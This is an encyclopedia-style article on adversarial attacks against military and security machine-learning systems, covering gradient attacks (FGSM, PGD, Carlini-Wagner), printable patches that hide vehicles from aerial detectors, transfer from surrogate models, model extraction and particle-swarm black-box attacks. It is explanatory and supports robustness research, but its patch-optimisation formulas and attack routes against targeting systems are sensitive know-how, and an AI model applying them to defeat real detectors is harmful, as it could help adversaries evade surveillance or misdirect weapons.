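# Adversarial robustness of military and security AI

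## What is an adversarial input, and which military and security systems face one?

An *adversarial input* is one that someone has designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, such as a photograph with faint changes to its pixels, a truck with a printed pattern on its roof, or a network connection with altered timing. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when an opponent with specified capabilities chooses its inputs. It matters to armed forces and network defenders because their opponents partly control what their models take in. For example, a drone's camera films the enemy's vehicles, and an intrusion detector analyzes traffic that an intruder sends.

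### Classifiers, detectors and the decision boundary

Most of the models at issue are classifiers. A classifier takes in a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For a grey-scale image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses from 0 to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual last step. The network computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The class with the largest number becomes the label, and that number is the confidence score. Users tend to read it as a probability, but the calculation does not guarantee that a model is right nine times in ten when its score is 0.9.

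An object detector has to locate objects as well as label them. It proposes many rectangles on the image, called bounding boxes, and gives each a label and a score. To hide a vehicle, an attacker must therefore spoil the result in several boxes of different sizes. This makes detectors harder to evade than classifiers, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

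A toy classifier with three pixels is enough to show where the weakness lies. Suppose it computes

$$s = 2x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 0.7$$

and returns "vehicle" when $s$ is above 0 and "background" otherwise. The image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) gives $s = 0.2$, so the label is "vehicle", with a confidence of about 0.55. All the images for which $s$ is exactly 0 make up the decision boundary, the surface on which the label changes. Now darken the first and third pixels by 0.05 and brighten the second by 0.05. The score drops to −0.05 and the label flips. Brighten all three by 0.05 instead, a change of the same size, and the score rises to 0.25. What counts is the direction of the change, and an attacker looks for a direction that leads across the boundary. In a real network the boundary bends through a space with thousands of dimensions.

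### Design, accident and weather

Definitions differ on whether an adversarial input must closely resemble the original and look natural. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theory paper, requires the change to the original input (the *perturbation*) to be small and the result to look natural. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian, 2020), a study from the US Military Academy at West Point, requires only that an attacker intended the mistake. The wider definition suits security better, since an enemy who alters an object with paint seldom needs it to look normal to people nearby. Real attackers also often use crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among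 them, made by cropping, masking or blurring images without any optimisation.

An adversarial input differs from ordinary error because someone intends it to make the model fail. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. The institute mentions it alongside reports of glitches in the drone's lock-on mode, so a glitch is the natural explanation. Footage alone would rarely settle such a case, because a deliberately caused miss can look the same as an accidental one. A shift in conditions is another unintended cause of error. Snow, dust or a new type of vehicle makes the inputs differ from the data on which the model trained, and accuracy falls.

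Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, added random noise to images of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still labeled about half correctly. Perturbations designed against a particular network, at roughly a sixteenth of that strength, reduced its accuracy to zero. An ordinary test therefore measures accuracy on inputs that no adversary chose, and gives little idea of how the model would handle the worst input an enemy could produce. It also measures only the model, whereas *operational reliability*, the probability that the whole system, including people, does its task in the conditions of use, depends on glitches, weather and attacks.

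Adversarial inputs are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but histories usually start with spam filters in 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to the words of a message could get it past a linear classifier while leaving it readable. Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and padding their messages with innocent ones. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep networks for images and coined the term "adversarial examples". Battista Biggio and colleagues independently published a similar method that year. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) complain that newcomers date the whole field from 2014 and rediscover what was already known, and they point to a decade of earlier work on spam and malware.

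### How large is a perturbation?

Researchers mostly use three measures, which Carlini and Wagner define as follows. $L_0$ is the number of pixels that differ between the original and the altered image. $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance: square each pixel's change, add up the squares and take the root. $L_\infty$ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel. Here are two perturbations that both turn the toy "vehicle" into "background":

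| Change to the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) | New score | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pixels, by 0.05 each | −0.05 | 3 | 0.087 | 0.05 |
| First pixel only, by 0.15 | −0.10 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The first is smaller by $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, the second by $L_0$, so a claim that a model withstands "small" perturbations means little without a stated measure and limit. A real image gives an attacker far more than three pixels to change. Carlini and Wagner made a large image classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, an invisible change with an $L_\infty$ of about 0.004 on the usual 256-step scale.

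They also concede that no such distance perfectly matches human perception, and the match is worse outside digital images. A sticker on a vehicle changes few pixels but may change them completely. In network traffic, some features can only be 0 or 1, some change together, and Alhajjar and colleagues note that others are outside the attacker's control. A numerically small change may therefore describe a connection that could never exist, or an attack that no longer works.

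### What the attacker chooses

Attacks differ in when they occur. An *evasion attack* manipulates the inputs a trained model receives in use, while a *poisoning attack* corrupts the data or the model before or during training. A backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker first plants a hidden association in the model, for instance between a certain symbol and the label "civilian", and later displays the symbol.

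Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In a *white-box attack* the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. Testers assume this to find the worst case. In a *black-box attack* the attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. Each submission is a *query*, which may return the full confidence scores or only the label. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker always knows something about the model. For example, anyone attacking a vehicle detector knows that it takes in pixels and that its training data contained vehicles.

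Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they work through interfaces that are open for normal use, and report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is persuasive for a commercial cloud service, but a detector on a classified network has no such interface, so an enemy may be unable to make any queries undetected.

The attacker's last choice is the goal. Alhajjar and colleagues distinguish a *targeted attack*, meant to produce one particular wrong label, from a *reliability attack*, meant to cause as many errors as possible so that people stop trusting the system. Making a detector label friendly vehicles as hostile is a targeted attack, while flooding analysts with random mistakes is a reliability attack. Against an intrusion detector with only two labels, the attacker has no choice of wrong label, because malicious traffic can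 only be mislabeled as normal.

### Working on a copy

An attacker who cannot study the target can study a stand-in, or *surrogate model*. One way to get one is *model extraction*, reconstructing a model from its answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated this against the online services of BigML and Amazon. The toy classifier shows why confidence scores are so useful to an attacker. It has four unknown numbers, three weights and a constant, and each confidence score $p$ gives one linear equation in them, because $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ equals $s$. Four well-chosen queries therefore recover the model exactly. A deep network is harder to recover exactly, but an attacker can still train a surrogate on its answers. Returning only labels makes extraction less effective but does not prevent it.

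The surrogate is useful because an adversarial input made on one model often works against another, which is called *transfer*. When Szegedy and colleagues took inputs that always fooled one digit classifier and fed them to others, the error rate ranged from 2 per cent to 87 per cent, with the highest figure between two linear models that differed only in a training setting. Similar models seem to share weaknesses, so the origin of a military model matters. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Ukraine retrained publicly available models on its own frontline data and put them on drones. Russia can download the same starting models but does not have the Ukrainian data, and results on handwritten digits do not show how often adversarial inputs would still transfer after the retraining.

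### The exposed systems

**Aerial surveillance** software marks objects in overhead video or still images for an analyst. The first product of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, analysed footage from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that its accuracy on people, vehicles and types of building was about 80 per cent after a week of combat trials, even without an enemy trying to cause errors.

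**Aided target recognition** does a similar job for a crew or gunner, often using infrared images, which record heat. **Radar image recognition** works on images that a computer assembles from radar echoes, mainly those of synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which uses the movement of the aircraft or satellite to sharpen the image. Vassilev and colleagues count infrared and SAR as image data, so the same taxonomy covers them. This does not show whether an enemy can physically produce the required change in heat or radar echoes.

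**Drone terminal guidance** uses images from a small camera. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv in which a pilot steered a drone, selected a car, waited for a red flash to confirm the lock, and let go of the stick. On this model, an onboard neural network trained on hours of combat footage flies the last 500 metres. A speaker in CSIS's event transcript *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* says the hardware can be as simple as an add-on module with a camera and a chip. A person still selects the target, but no one is steering if an adversarial input takes effect after the lock.

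**Network intrusion detection** systems classify each traffic record as benign or malicious. An attack generates traffic, so the attacker produces part of the system's input.

An adversarial input would usually reach a **decision support** platform indirectly, as an upstream detector's wrong label, which looks like any other report. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* separates the Maven programme, which includes automated target recognition, from the Maven Smart System, a software platform that fuses data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the platform's users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, during the conflict with Iran. It also quotes a Pentagon official who credits the platform with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in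 38 days.

Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence, also includes sonar classifiers that tell friendly ships from hostile ones among the systems that face adversarial inputs, but cites no experiment or incident.

### Eight points of attack

The model is only one place to strike. In March 2025 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA presented a diagram of a battlefield AI pipeline with eight numbered openings, as part of SABER, a programme to test such systems by attacking them. The slides, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, also state that nobody had yet practically demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings, so the diagram is a map of possibilities and no record of incidents. It gives each opening a short phrase. For a vehicle detector they might work like this:

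1. **The environment, to poison training data.** The enemy parks decoys where reconnaissance flights collect footage, and analysts label them as tanks.
2. **The sensors.** The enemy interferes with the device itself, for example by shining a laser into a camera.
3. **The feed from sensor to data store.** The image leaves the camera intact and somebody corrupts it on the way.
4. **The database.** An intruder gets into the stored training data and alters images or labels.
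5. **The model.** An intruder changes the parameters directly, or replaces the model before it reaches the unit that will use it.
6. **The inference feed.** The enemy degrades the live data going into the finished model.
7. **Probing.** The enemy sends queries to extract information about the model or to recreate its training data.
8. **A backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch.** The enemy displays a pattern in the field. A trigger works only if somebody has planted the backdoor beforehand. An *adversarial patch*, a printed or painted pattern optimised to make a detector miss or misname an object, can work on a model that nobody has tampered with.

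These points of attack require very different access. An attacker needs a break-in or an accomplice to alter the database or the model, but can park a decoy or paint a roof without either. Bastian argues that most academic work had ignored both physically realisable attacks and the full pipeline, and that nobody had combined physical, cyber and electronic attacks into one sequence. In such a sequence, an enemy might probe a detector, train a surrogate model on its outputs, and use the surrogate to design a patch for vehicles the detector has not yet encountered.

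## How is an adversarial input computed from a model the attacker can inspect?

An attacker with a copy of a model can work out which way to change each pixel, using much the same calculation that trained the model. Training uses a *loss function*, a formula that turns the model's output and the correct label into one number, which is large when the model is badly wrong. A training program computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, then adjusts the parameters to lower it. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. These responses form the *gradient* of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$ for parameters $\theta$, image $x$ and correct label $y$. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, finds them all in a single pass back through the network.

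For the three-pixel classifier in the previous section, $s = 2x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 0.7$, the gradient of the score is the weights, (2, −2, 1). The loss on a real vehicle rises as the score falls, so the gradient of the loss has the opposite signs. Darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the second therefore raises the loss, which is the same change that flipped the label earlier.

### One step, many steps, or the shortest way

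Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The perturbation is

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

where sign replaces each number by +1 or −1 and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. Every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$, even one that barely affects the loss, because an $L_\infty$ limit makes its movement free. On handwritten digits with an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, a simple classifier got 99.9 per cent of the altered images wrong. A deeper network got 89.4 per cent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

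The gradient describes the loss only close to the starting image. In a deep network the slopes change along the way, so one long step can miss, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM underestimates how vulnerable a model is in the worst case. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

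$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which brings the image back within the allowed limits whenever a step takes it outside them. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.60, may change by at most 0.05, and moves down in steps of 0.02. It goes to 0.58, then 0.56, then 0.54, which is below the limit, so the projection returns it to 0.55.

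A search like this could get stuck at a weak adversarial input. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but reached very similar losses. The researchers conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. Their evidence comes from two datasets of small images, yet PGD has become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

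FGSM and PGD fix a limit and do as much damage as they can within it. Carlini and Wagner instead look for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that produces a chosen label $t$:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

$Z$ stands for the raw class scores before softmax. The function $f$ is positive while some other label scores higher than $t$, and falls to zero when $t$ draws level. The constant $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching label $t$ relative to keeping the change small. If $c$ is too small, the image stays the same, and if it is too large, the size of the change has no effect on the search. Carlini and Wagner find a good value with 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of gradient descent, so the attack is far slower than FGSM. Setting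 $\kappa$ above zero makes the search continue until $t$ leads by a margin, which helps when the attacker plans to use the result on another model.

In the toy classifier, the shortest path to the boundary has an $L_2$ length of about 0.067 and changes the first two pixels by 0.044 and the third by 0.022. The equal change of 0.05 to all three pixels had a length of 0.087. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $f$ and found that the resulting perturbations differed threefold in size. The loss that earlier work had mostly recommended performed worst.

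### Why tiny changes add up

For example, a linear classifier might have 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel of a 100-by-100 grey-scale image, and weights that are all +0.01 or −0.01. It labels an image "vehicle" if the score is above 0 and "background" if it is below, and an image of a truck scores +0.8. The attacker may change each input by 0.01, roughly two and a half of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 lower it by 1.0, to −0.2, and the classifier labels the truck "background".

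If the attacker instead chooses the signs at random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical shift is 0.0001 multiplied by the square root of 10,000, which is 0.01. Flipping the label would take a shift 80 times as large, which practically never happens by chance.

| Number of inputs | Shift from directed changes | Typical shift from random signs |
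|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

The directed shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the vulnerability of neural networks mainly to this effect, because networks behave linearly enough for many negligible changes to add up. It also explains why a model can withstand heavy random noise but fail on a much weaker designed perturbation. For a purely linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the size limit. It raised the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent.

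Real networks are not linear, as the example assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on piecewise-linear networks, which bend where their linear pieces meet. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more bends than a path in a random direction. Carlini and Wagner, however, found that the target label's raw score changed almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version. These findings can both be true if the bends are numerous but slight. The linear account is therefore useful for explaining why the attack works, even though it describes the network poorly.

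The example also assumes that an ordinary truck scores only 0.8, when the weights could produce far larger scores, and that the attacker can change every input, which someone using paint cannot do. If the attacker can change only 100 of the 10,000 inputs, changes of 0.01 shift the score by just 0.01. To shift it by 1.0, the attacker would have to turn each of the 100 from black to white or the reverse, which is why patterns for real objects tend to be conspicuous.

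### From pixels to painted objects

A pattern on a roof has to work from whatever angle and distance the camera happens to see it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by averaging over the conditions, a method they call expectation over transformation:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y' \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

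Each $t$ is one way the object could appear to the camera, drawn from a range $T$ of rotations, distances, lighting, camera noise and printing errors. $P(y' \mid t(x'))$ is the model's confidence in the attacker's label $y'$ for that view, $d$ measures how different the object looks, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that difference. The program renders a batch of random views, averages their gradients, uses the result to update $x'$, then repeats with new views. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle designed this way, and a classifier labeled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. Making the attack work across a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation.

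The usual objective for attacking detectors goes back to *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), which attacked YOLOv2, an early member of a widely used family of fast detectors. YOLOv2 gives each candidate box an *objectness* score, an estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object. The attack program pastes the current patch onto every person in a set of photographs, with random rotation, scale, brightness and noise. It then runs the detector, takes the highest objectness score in each image, and computes the gradient of that score with respect to the patch's pixels. It targets the highest score because the person is still detected if even one box remains.

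Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, use the same kind of objective to hide cars from an overhead camera. For a patch $P$ on image $i$, they minimise

$$L_i(P) = \max(\hat{S}_i) + 0.01 \cdot \mathrm{NPS}(P) + 2.5 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P)$$

The first term is the highest objectness score. The other two are penalties, which Thys and colleagues define as

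$$\mathrm{NPS}(P) = \sum_{p \in P} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P) = \sum_{p \in P} \sqrt{(p - p_{\text{below}})^2 + (p - p_{\text{right}})^2}$$

NPS, the non-printability score, adds up each pixel's distance from the nearest colour in $C$, the set of colours a printer can produce. TV, total variation, compares each pixel with the one below it and the one to its right. It is large when neighbours differ sharply, so the penalty favours smooth blotches over fine speckle, which a distant camera would blur away.

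How well a patch hides people from a detector depends heavily on which score it is designed to lower. When Thys and colleagues used a patch to lower objectness, the score for whether a region contains any object, the detector found 26 per cent of the people it had found without a patch. It found 78 per cent with a patch that lowered the score for "person", and 87 per cent with a patch of random noise. Attacking class scores also tended to make the detector label people as something else, and one patch that lowered class and objectness scores together came to resemble a teddy bear.

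Woo and Lee conclude that adding snow, rain and fog to the training images did not help their roof patch, but the case against weather looks weak. The patch trained with weather lowered objectness by 54 per cent on average, compared with 73 per cent for the patch trained without it. However, average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and locates objects, fell further with the weather-trained patch, from 56 per cent to 4, compared with 6 for the other. An attacker would care more about whether the detector misses the car than about the car's average objectness score.

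Recent YOLO versions no longer compute objectness, so *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, lowers the highest class score instead. It also omits the two penalties. The pattern consists of angular cells in a fixed camouflage palette, and the program moves only the 256 points that define the cells. The result looks much more like real camouflage, but repainting a finished pattern in another palette removed nearly all of its effect, because the shapes and colours depend on each other.

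### Attacking a stand-in

An attacker who lacks the target runs the same optimisation on a surrogate model and relies on the result transferring to the target. The linear example shows how this can fail. Suppose the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's on 75 per cent of the 10,000 inputs. The changes to those inputs lower the target's score by 0.75 and the other changes raise it by 0.25, so the score falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and the target still classifies the truck as a "vehicle". To succeed, the attacker needs agreement on more than 90 per cent of the inputs, or a bigger change to each input. With a change of 0.02 per input, 75 per cent agreement is enough, but the attacker cannot measure the agreement without the target.

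Adversarial inputs transfer best between similar models. Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023), in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, optimised a patch on the small version of YOLOv5 to hide cars in drone footage. The attack success rate, the share of previously detected cars that the detector then missed, was 78 per cent on that model. It was 76 per cent on the same architecture trained from a different starting point, and 69 to 79 per cent on the large version. These results are too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that an attacker needs to know only the architecture, because all the models were trained on the same collection of drone images, and an enemy's detector would have been trained on others.

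The results vary between detector families. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, made patches against pedestrian detectors and tested each patch on the other detectors. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, while D-DETR is built on a transformer, the architecture behind language models.

| Patch optimised on | Tested on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
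| YOLO versions | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |
| YOLO versions | D-DETR | 16–62% |
| D-DETR | YOLO versions | 74–75% |

The same paper also reports 79 per cent for a patch made on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with the second row. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports strong transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions. But *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes attacks that transfer well between models related to DETR and much less well to Faster R-CNN. These papers use different methods and test images, so the safest conclusion is that transfer across families sometimes works well, but nobody can yet predict when.

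Patches made on older detectors tend to work poorly on newer ones. Huang and colleagues tested seven published patches made on YOLOv2 against the smallest versions of YOLOv8, v10 and v12. With six of the patches, all three detectors still found at least 92 per cent of the people. The seventh, AdvReal, cut that to 83 per cent on v8 and 86 per cent on v10. Huang and colleagues' own patch cut it further, to 64 per cent on v8 and 67 per cent on v10, but v12 still found 92 per cent. The Fraunhofer camouflage did better against recent models. Optimised on one version of YOLOv10, it lowered average precision by 0.18 to 0.51 (on a scale from 0 to 1) across models from YOLOv9 to v12, in purely digital tests on computer-generated people.

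Attackers can improve their odds by optimising a pattern against several surrogates at once, so that it does not depend on the quirks of one. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this with two detectors and reports a substantial effect on others not used in the optimisation. There are many other transfer attacks, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) sorts more than a hundred of those on image classifiers into six families.

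### When would an enemy have the model?

Carlini and Wagner call full access to the model a "conservative and realistic assumption" because an attacker can train a substitute and transfer adversarial inputs from it to the target. The figures above make it doubtful that the assumption is realistic. Even in Mądry and colleagues' experiments with small images, a network hardened against attack kept 64 per cent accuracy when the adversarial inputs were computed from another network and 46 per cent when the attacker had the network itself. Woo and Lee treat white-box results as an upper bound on vulnerability, which is the better way to read them.

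In war, the most direct way to obtain a model is to capture the hardware it runs on. A drone that steers its own final approach without a radio link has to carry its detector on board, and some drones crash without being destroyed. Whether the finder can read the parameters depends on what survived and on whether the maker encrypted the storage. If the detector runs in a distant data centre, someone would have to steal it through an intrusion or an insider at the armed force or one of its suppliers. Theft has the advantage for the attacker that the owner may keep using the model without knowing, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

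An attacker doesn't need to steal an open-weight detector, because anyone can download its parameters. If a force uses the detector unchanged, the download gives the attacker full access. If the force has retrained it on its own footage, as Ukraine has done for its drones, the download is only a closely related surrogate, and attacks built on it may work less well. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, a thesis on hiding military drones, Quaranta (2025) found that published patches had only a limited effect on the new models, and so optimised fresh ones with full access to YOLOv5, v8 and v10.

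A captured or stolen copy of a model becomes less useful to an attacker each time the owner retrains the original, but perhaps only slowly. The drop from 78 to 76 per cent in Shrestha and colleagues' test suggests that a pattern can still work after the model's parameters change if the architecture and the data stay the same. There is little public evidence that any armed force has tried this, which is consistent with the DARPA assessment described earlier.

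An attacker who has the model may still not know the defences around it. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of car detection from the air, considers one attacker who knows both the retrained parameters and the defence, and another who knows neither and relies on transfer. It describes the second case as the most practical for the attacker. White-box access seems plausible for cheap drones that a force loses in large numbers, but much less plausible for a model on a guarded server. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) points out an intermediate case, in which many detectors reveal only their scores. The scores don't give an attacker a gradient, but they provide enough feedback for a search by trial and error.

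## How does particle swarm optimisation fool a model it cannot see inside?

Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) is a search method that needs only a score for each candidate. The attacker makes a group of altered copies of an image, called particles, submits each one to the target model, and moves them all towards the versions that have scored best so far. PSO doesn't use the model's gradient, so the attacker doesn't need the model's parameters. It belongs to *evolutionary optimisation*, a family of searches that improve a population of candidates by their scores. James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart proposed PSO in 1995 to simulate how flocks of birds look for food. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) traces its use in adversarial attacks to a 2016 study of face recognition.

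### One particle, one step

An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, so a particle's position $x_i$ is simply its version of the image. Its velocity $v_i$ is the change it makes next. In each round the program updates both:

$$v_i(t+1) = w\,v_i(t) + c_{\text{own}}\,r_1\,(p_i - x_i(t)) + c_{\text{swarm}}\,r_2\,(g - x_i(t))$$

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + v_i(t+1)$$

The inertia $w$ sets how much of its old velocity the particle keeps. The second term pulls it towards $p_i$, the best position this particle has found, and the third towards $g$, the best position any particle has found. The numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ are fresh random draws between 0 and 1, which stop the particles from all following the same path. Many programs lower the inertia during a run, so that the swarm searches widely at the start and more finely towards the end.

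Papers usually call the two weights $c_1$ and $c_2$, but they differ on which is which. *They Might Not Be Giants* (Mosli, Wright and colleagues, 2019) uses $c_1$ for the pull towards the swarm's best, while *mFI-PSO* (Shu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the pull towards the particle's own best. Someone who copies settings from one paper into another's code could therefore swap the weights by mistake. Mosli and colleagues set the swarm's pull to 2.0 and the particle's own to 0.5 on one dataset, and swapping these would make each particle favour its own best over the swarm's.

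In an example with two pixels of an image, a particle is at (0.50, 0.20) with a velocity of (0.02, −0.01). Its own best position so far is (0.52, 0.18), and the swarm's is (0.56, 0.24). Inertia is 0.7, the weight on the particle's own best is 0.5, the weight on the swarm's best is 0.4, and both random draws are 0.5.

| Contribution to the new velocity | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia: 0.7 × old velocity | 0.014 | −0.007 |
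| Own best: 0.5 × 0.5 × distance to it | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| Swarm best: 0.4 × 0.5 × distance to it | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| **New velocity** | **0.031** | **−0.004** |

The particle moves to (0.531, 0.196). If the original image is at (0.50, 0.20) and no pixel may change by more than 0.02, the program clips the first pixel to 0.52 and leaves the second unchanged, which gives (0.52, 0.196). In a real run, the swarm's best position would also be within that limit, but this example places it outside to show how clipping works.

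### AdversarialPSO

Mosli and colleagues called their attack AdversarialPSO. Its *fitness function*, the score that the search tries to raise, is

$$\text{Fitness} = |p_0 - p_1| - \frac{c}{n}\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

where $p_0$ is the model's confidence in the original label for the untouched image $x$, and $p_1$ its confidence in that label for the altered image $x'$. A particle that lowers the confidence from 0.92 to 0.55 earns 0.37, minus a penalty for the size of the change. In a targeted attack, the fitness is instead the rise in confidence for the label the attacker wants. The absolute value in the formula is a trap for anyone who programs it literally, because a particle that makes the model more confident in the right label would also score well. The paper's description in words counts only a drop.

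The penalty's strength depends on what $n$ means. If $n$ is the number of pixel values (3,072 for a small colour image), the penalty for a typical perturbation is less than 0.001 and only decides between candidates with nearly equal scores. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.pso_attack* (2019), a public implementation of the attack, divides by the number of particles instead. With its default settings, the penalty for the same perturbation is nearly 0.5, enough to cancel most of the gain from a successful attack. Two testers who both report "PSO" results may therefore have run quite different searches.

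The attack has three stages. During **initialisation**, the program copies the original image once for each particle, changes a random subset of pixel values in each copy, and queries the model to score the copies. For the small colour images, it used 10 particles and changed 5 per cent of the values.

In the **optimisation** stage the swarm moves as described above, except that the program uses only the sign of the velocity. The velocity in the worked step, (0.031, −0.004), would raise the first pixel's value and lower the second's, each by a random fraction of a set step size. The program also tries the centre of the swarm, a single step from the original image towards the swarm's best, and occasional random mutations. If five rounds bring no improvement, it doubles both the step size and the limit on the perturbation. This helps with difficult images, but because the attack has no firm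 limit, its success rates make it look stronger in comparison with attacks that do.

**Reduction** begins once the model gives a wrong label. The program goes back through the altered pixels and halves their distance from the original, checking the label each time, until the right label returns. It then undoes the last change. This removes unnecessary distortion that the swarm added, but requires more queries.

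Mosli and colleagues tested the attack on three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes). They compared it with ZOO, an attack from 2017 that estimates the gradient from queries. ZOO raises one pixel value slightly, lowers it slightly, and takes the difference between the two scores as the slope. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels would need 536,406 queries for one complete gradient, so ZOO samples a few pixels at a time. These are the results when any wrong label counts as success:

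| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AdversarialPSO | 96.3% | 593 | 4.14 |
| | ZOO | 100% | 384,000 | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | AdversarialPSO | 99.6% | 1,224 | 1.41 |
| | ZOO | 100% | 128,000 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet | AdversarialPSO | 82.0% | 2,833 | 3.83 |
| | ZOO | 88.9% | 1,280,000 | 1.20 |

In 2019 this was a large reduction in queries, although ZOO's perturbations were three to seven times smaller. The size of the reduction depends on which count of ZOO's queries is used. Mosli and colleagues calculated theirs from published iteration counts, and by that count ZOO used 450 times as many queries as PSO. Roith and colleagues list a later rerun of ZOO on ImageNet that averaged 16,800 queries, about six times as many as PSO. The settings differ, and an attack that stops at its first success uses fewer queries than one that keeps shrinking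 the perturbation.

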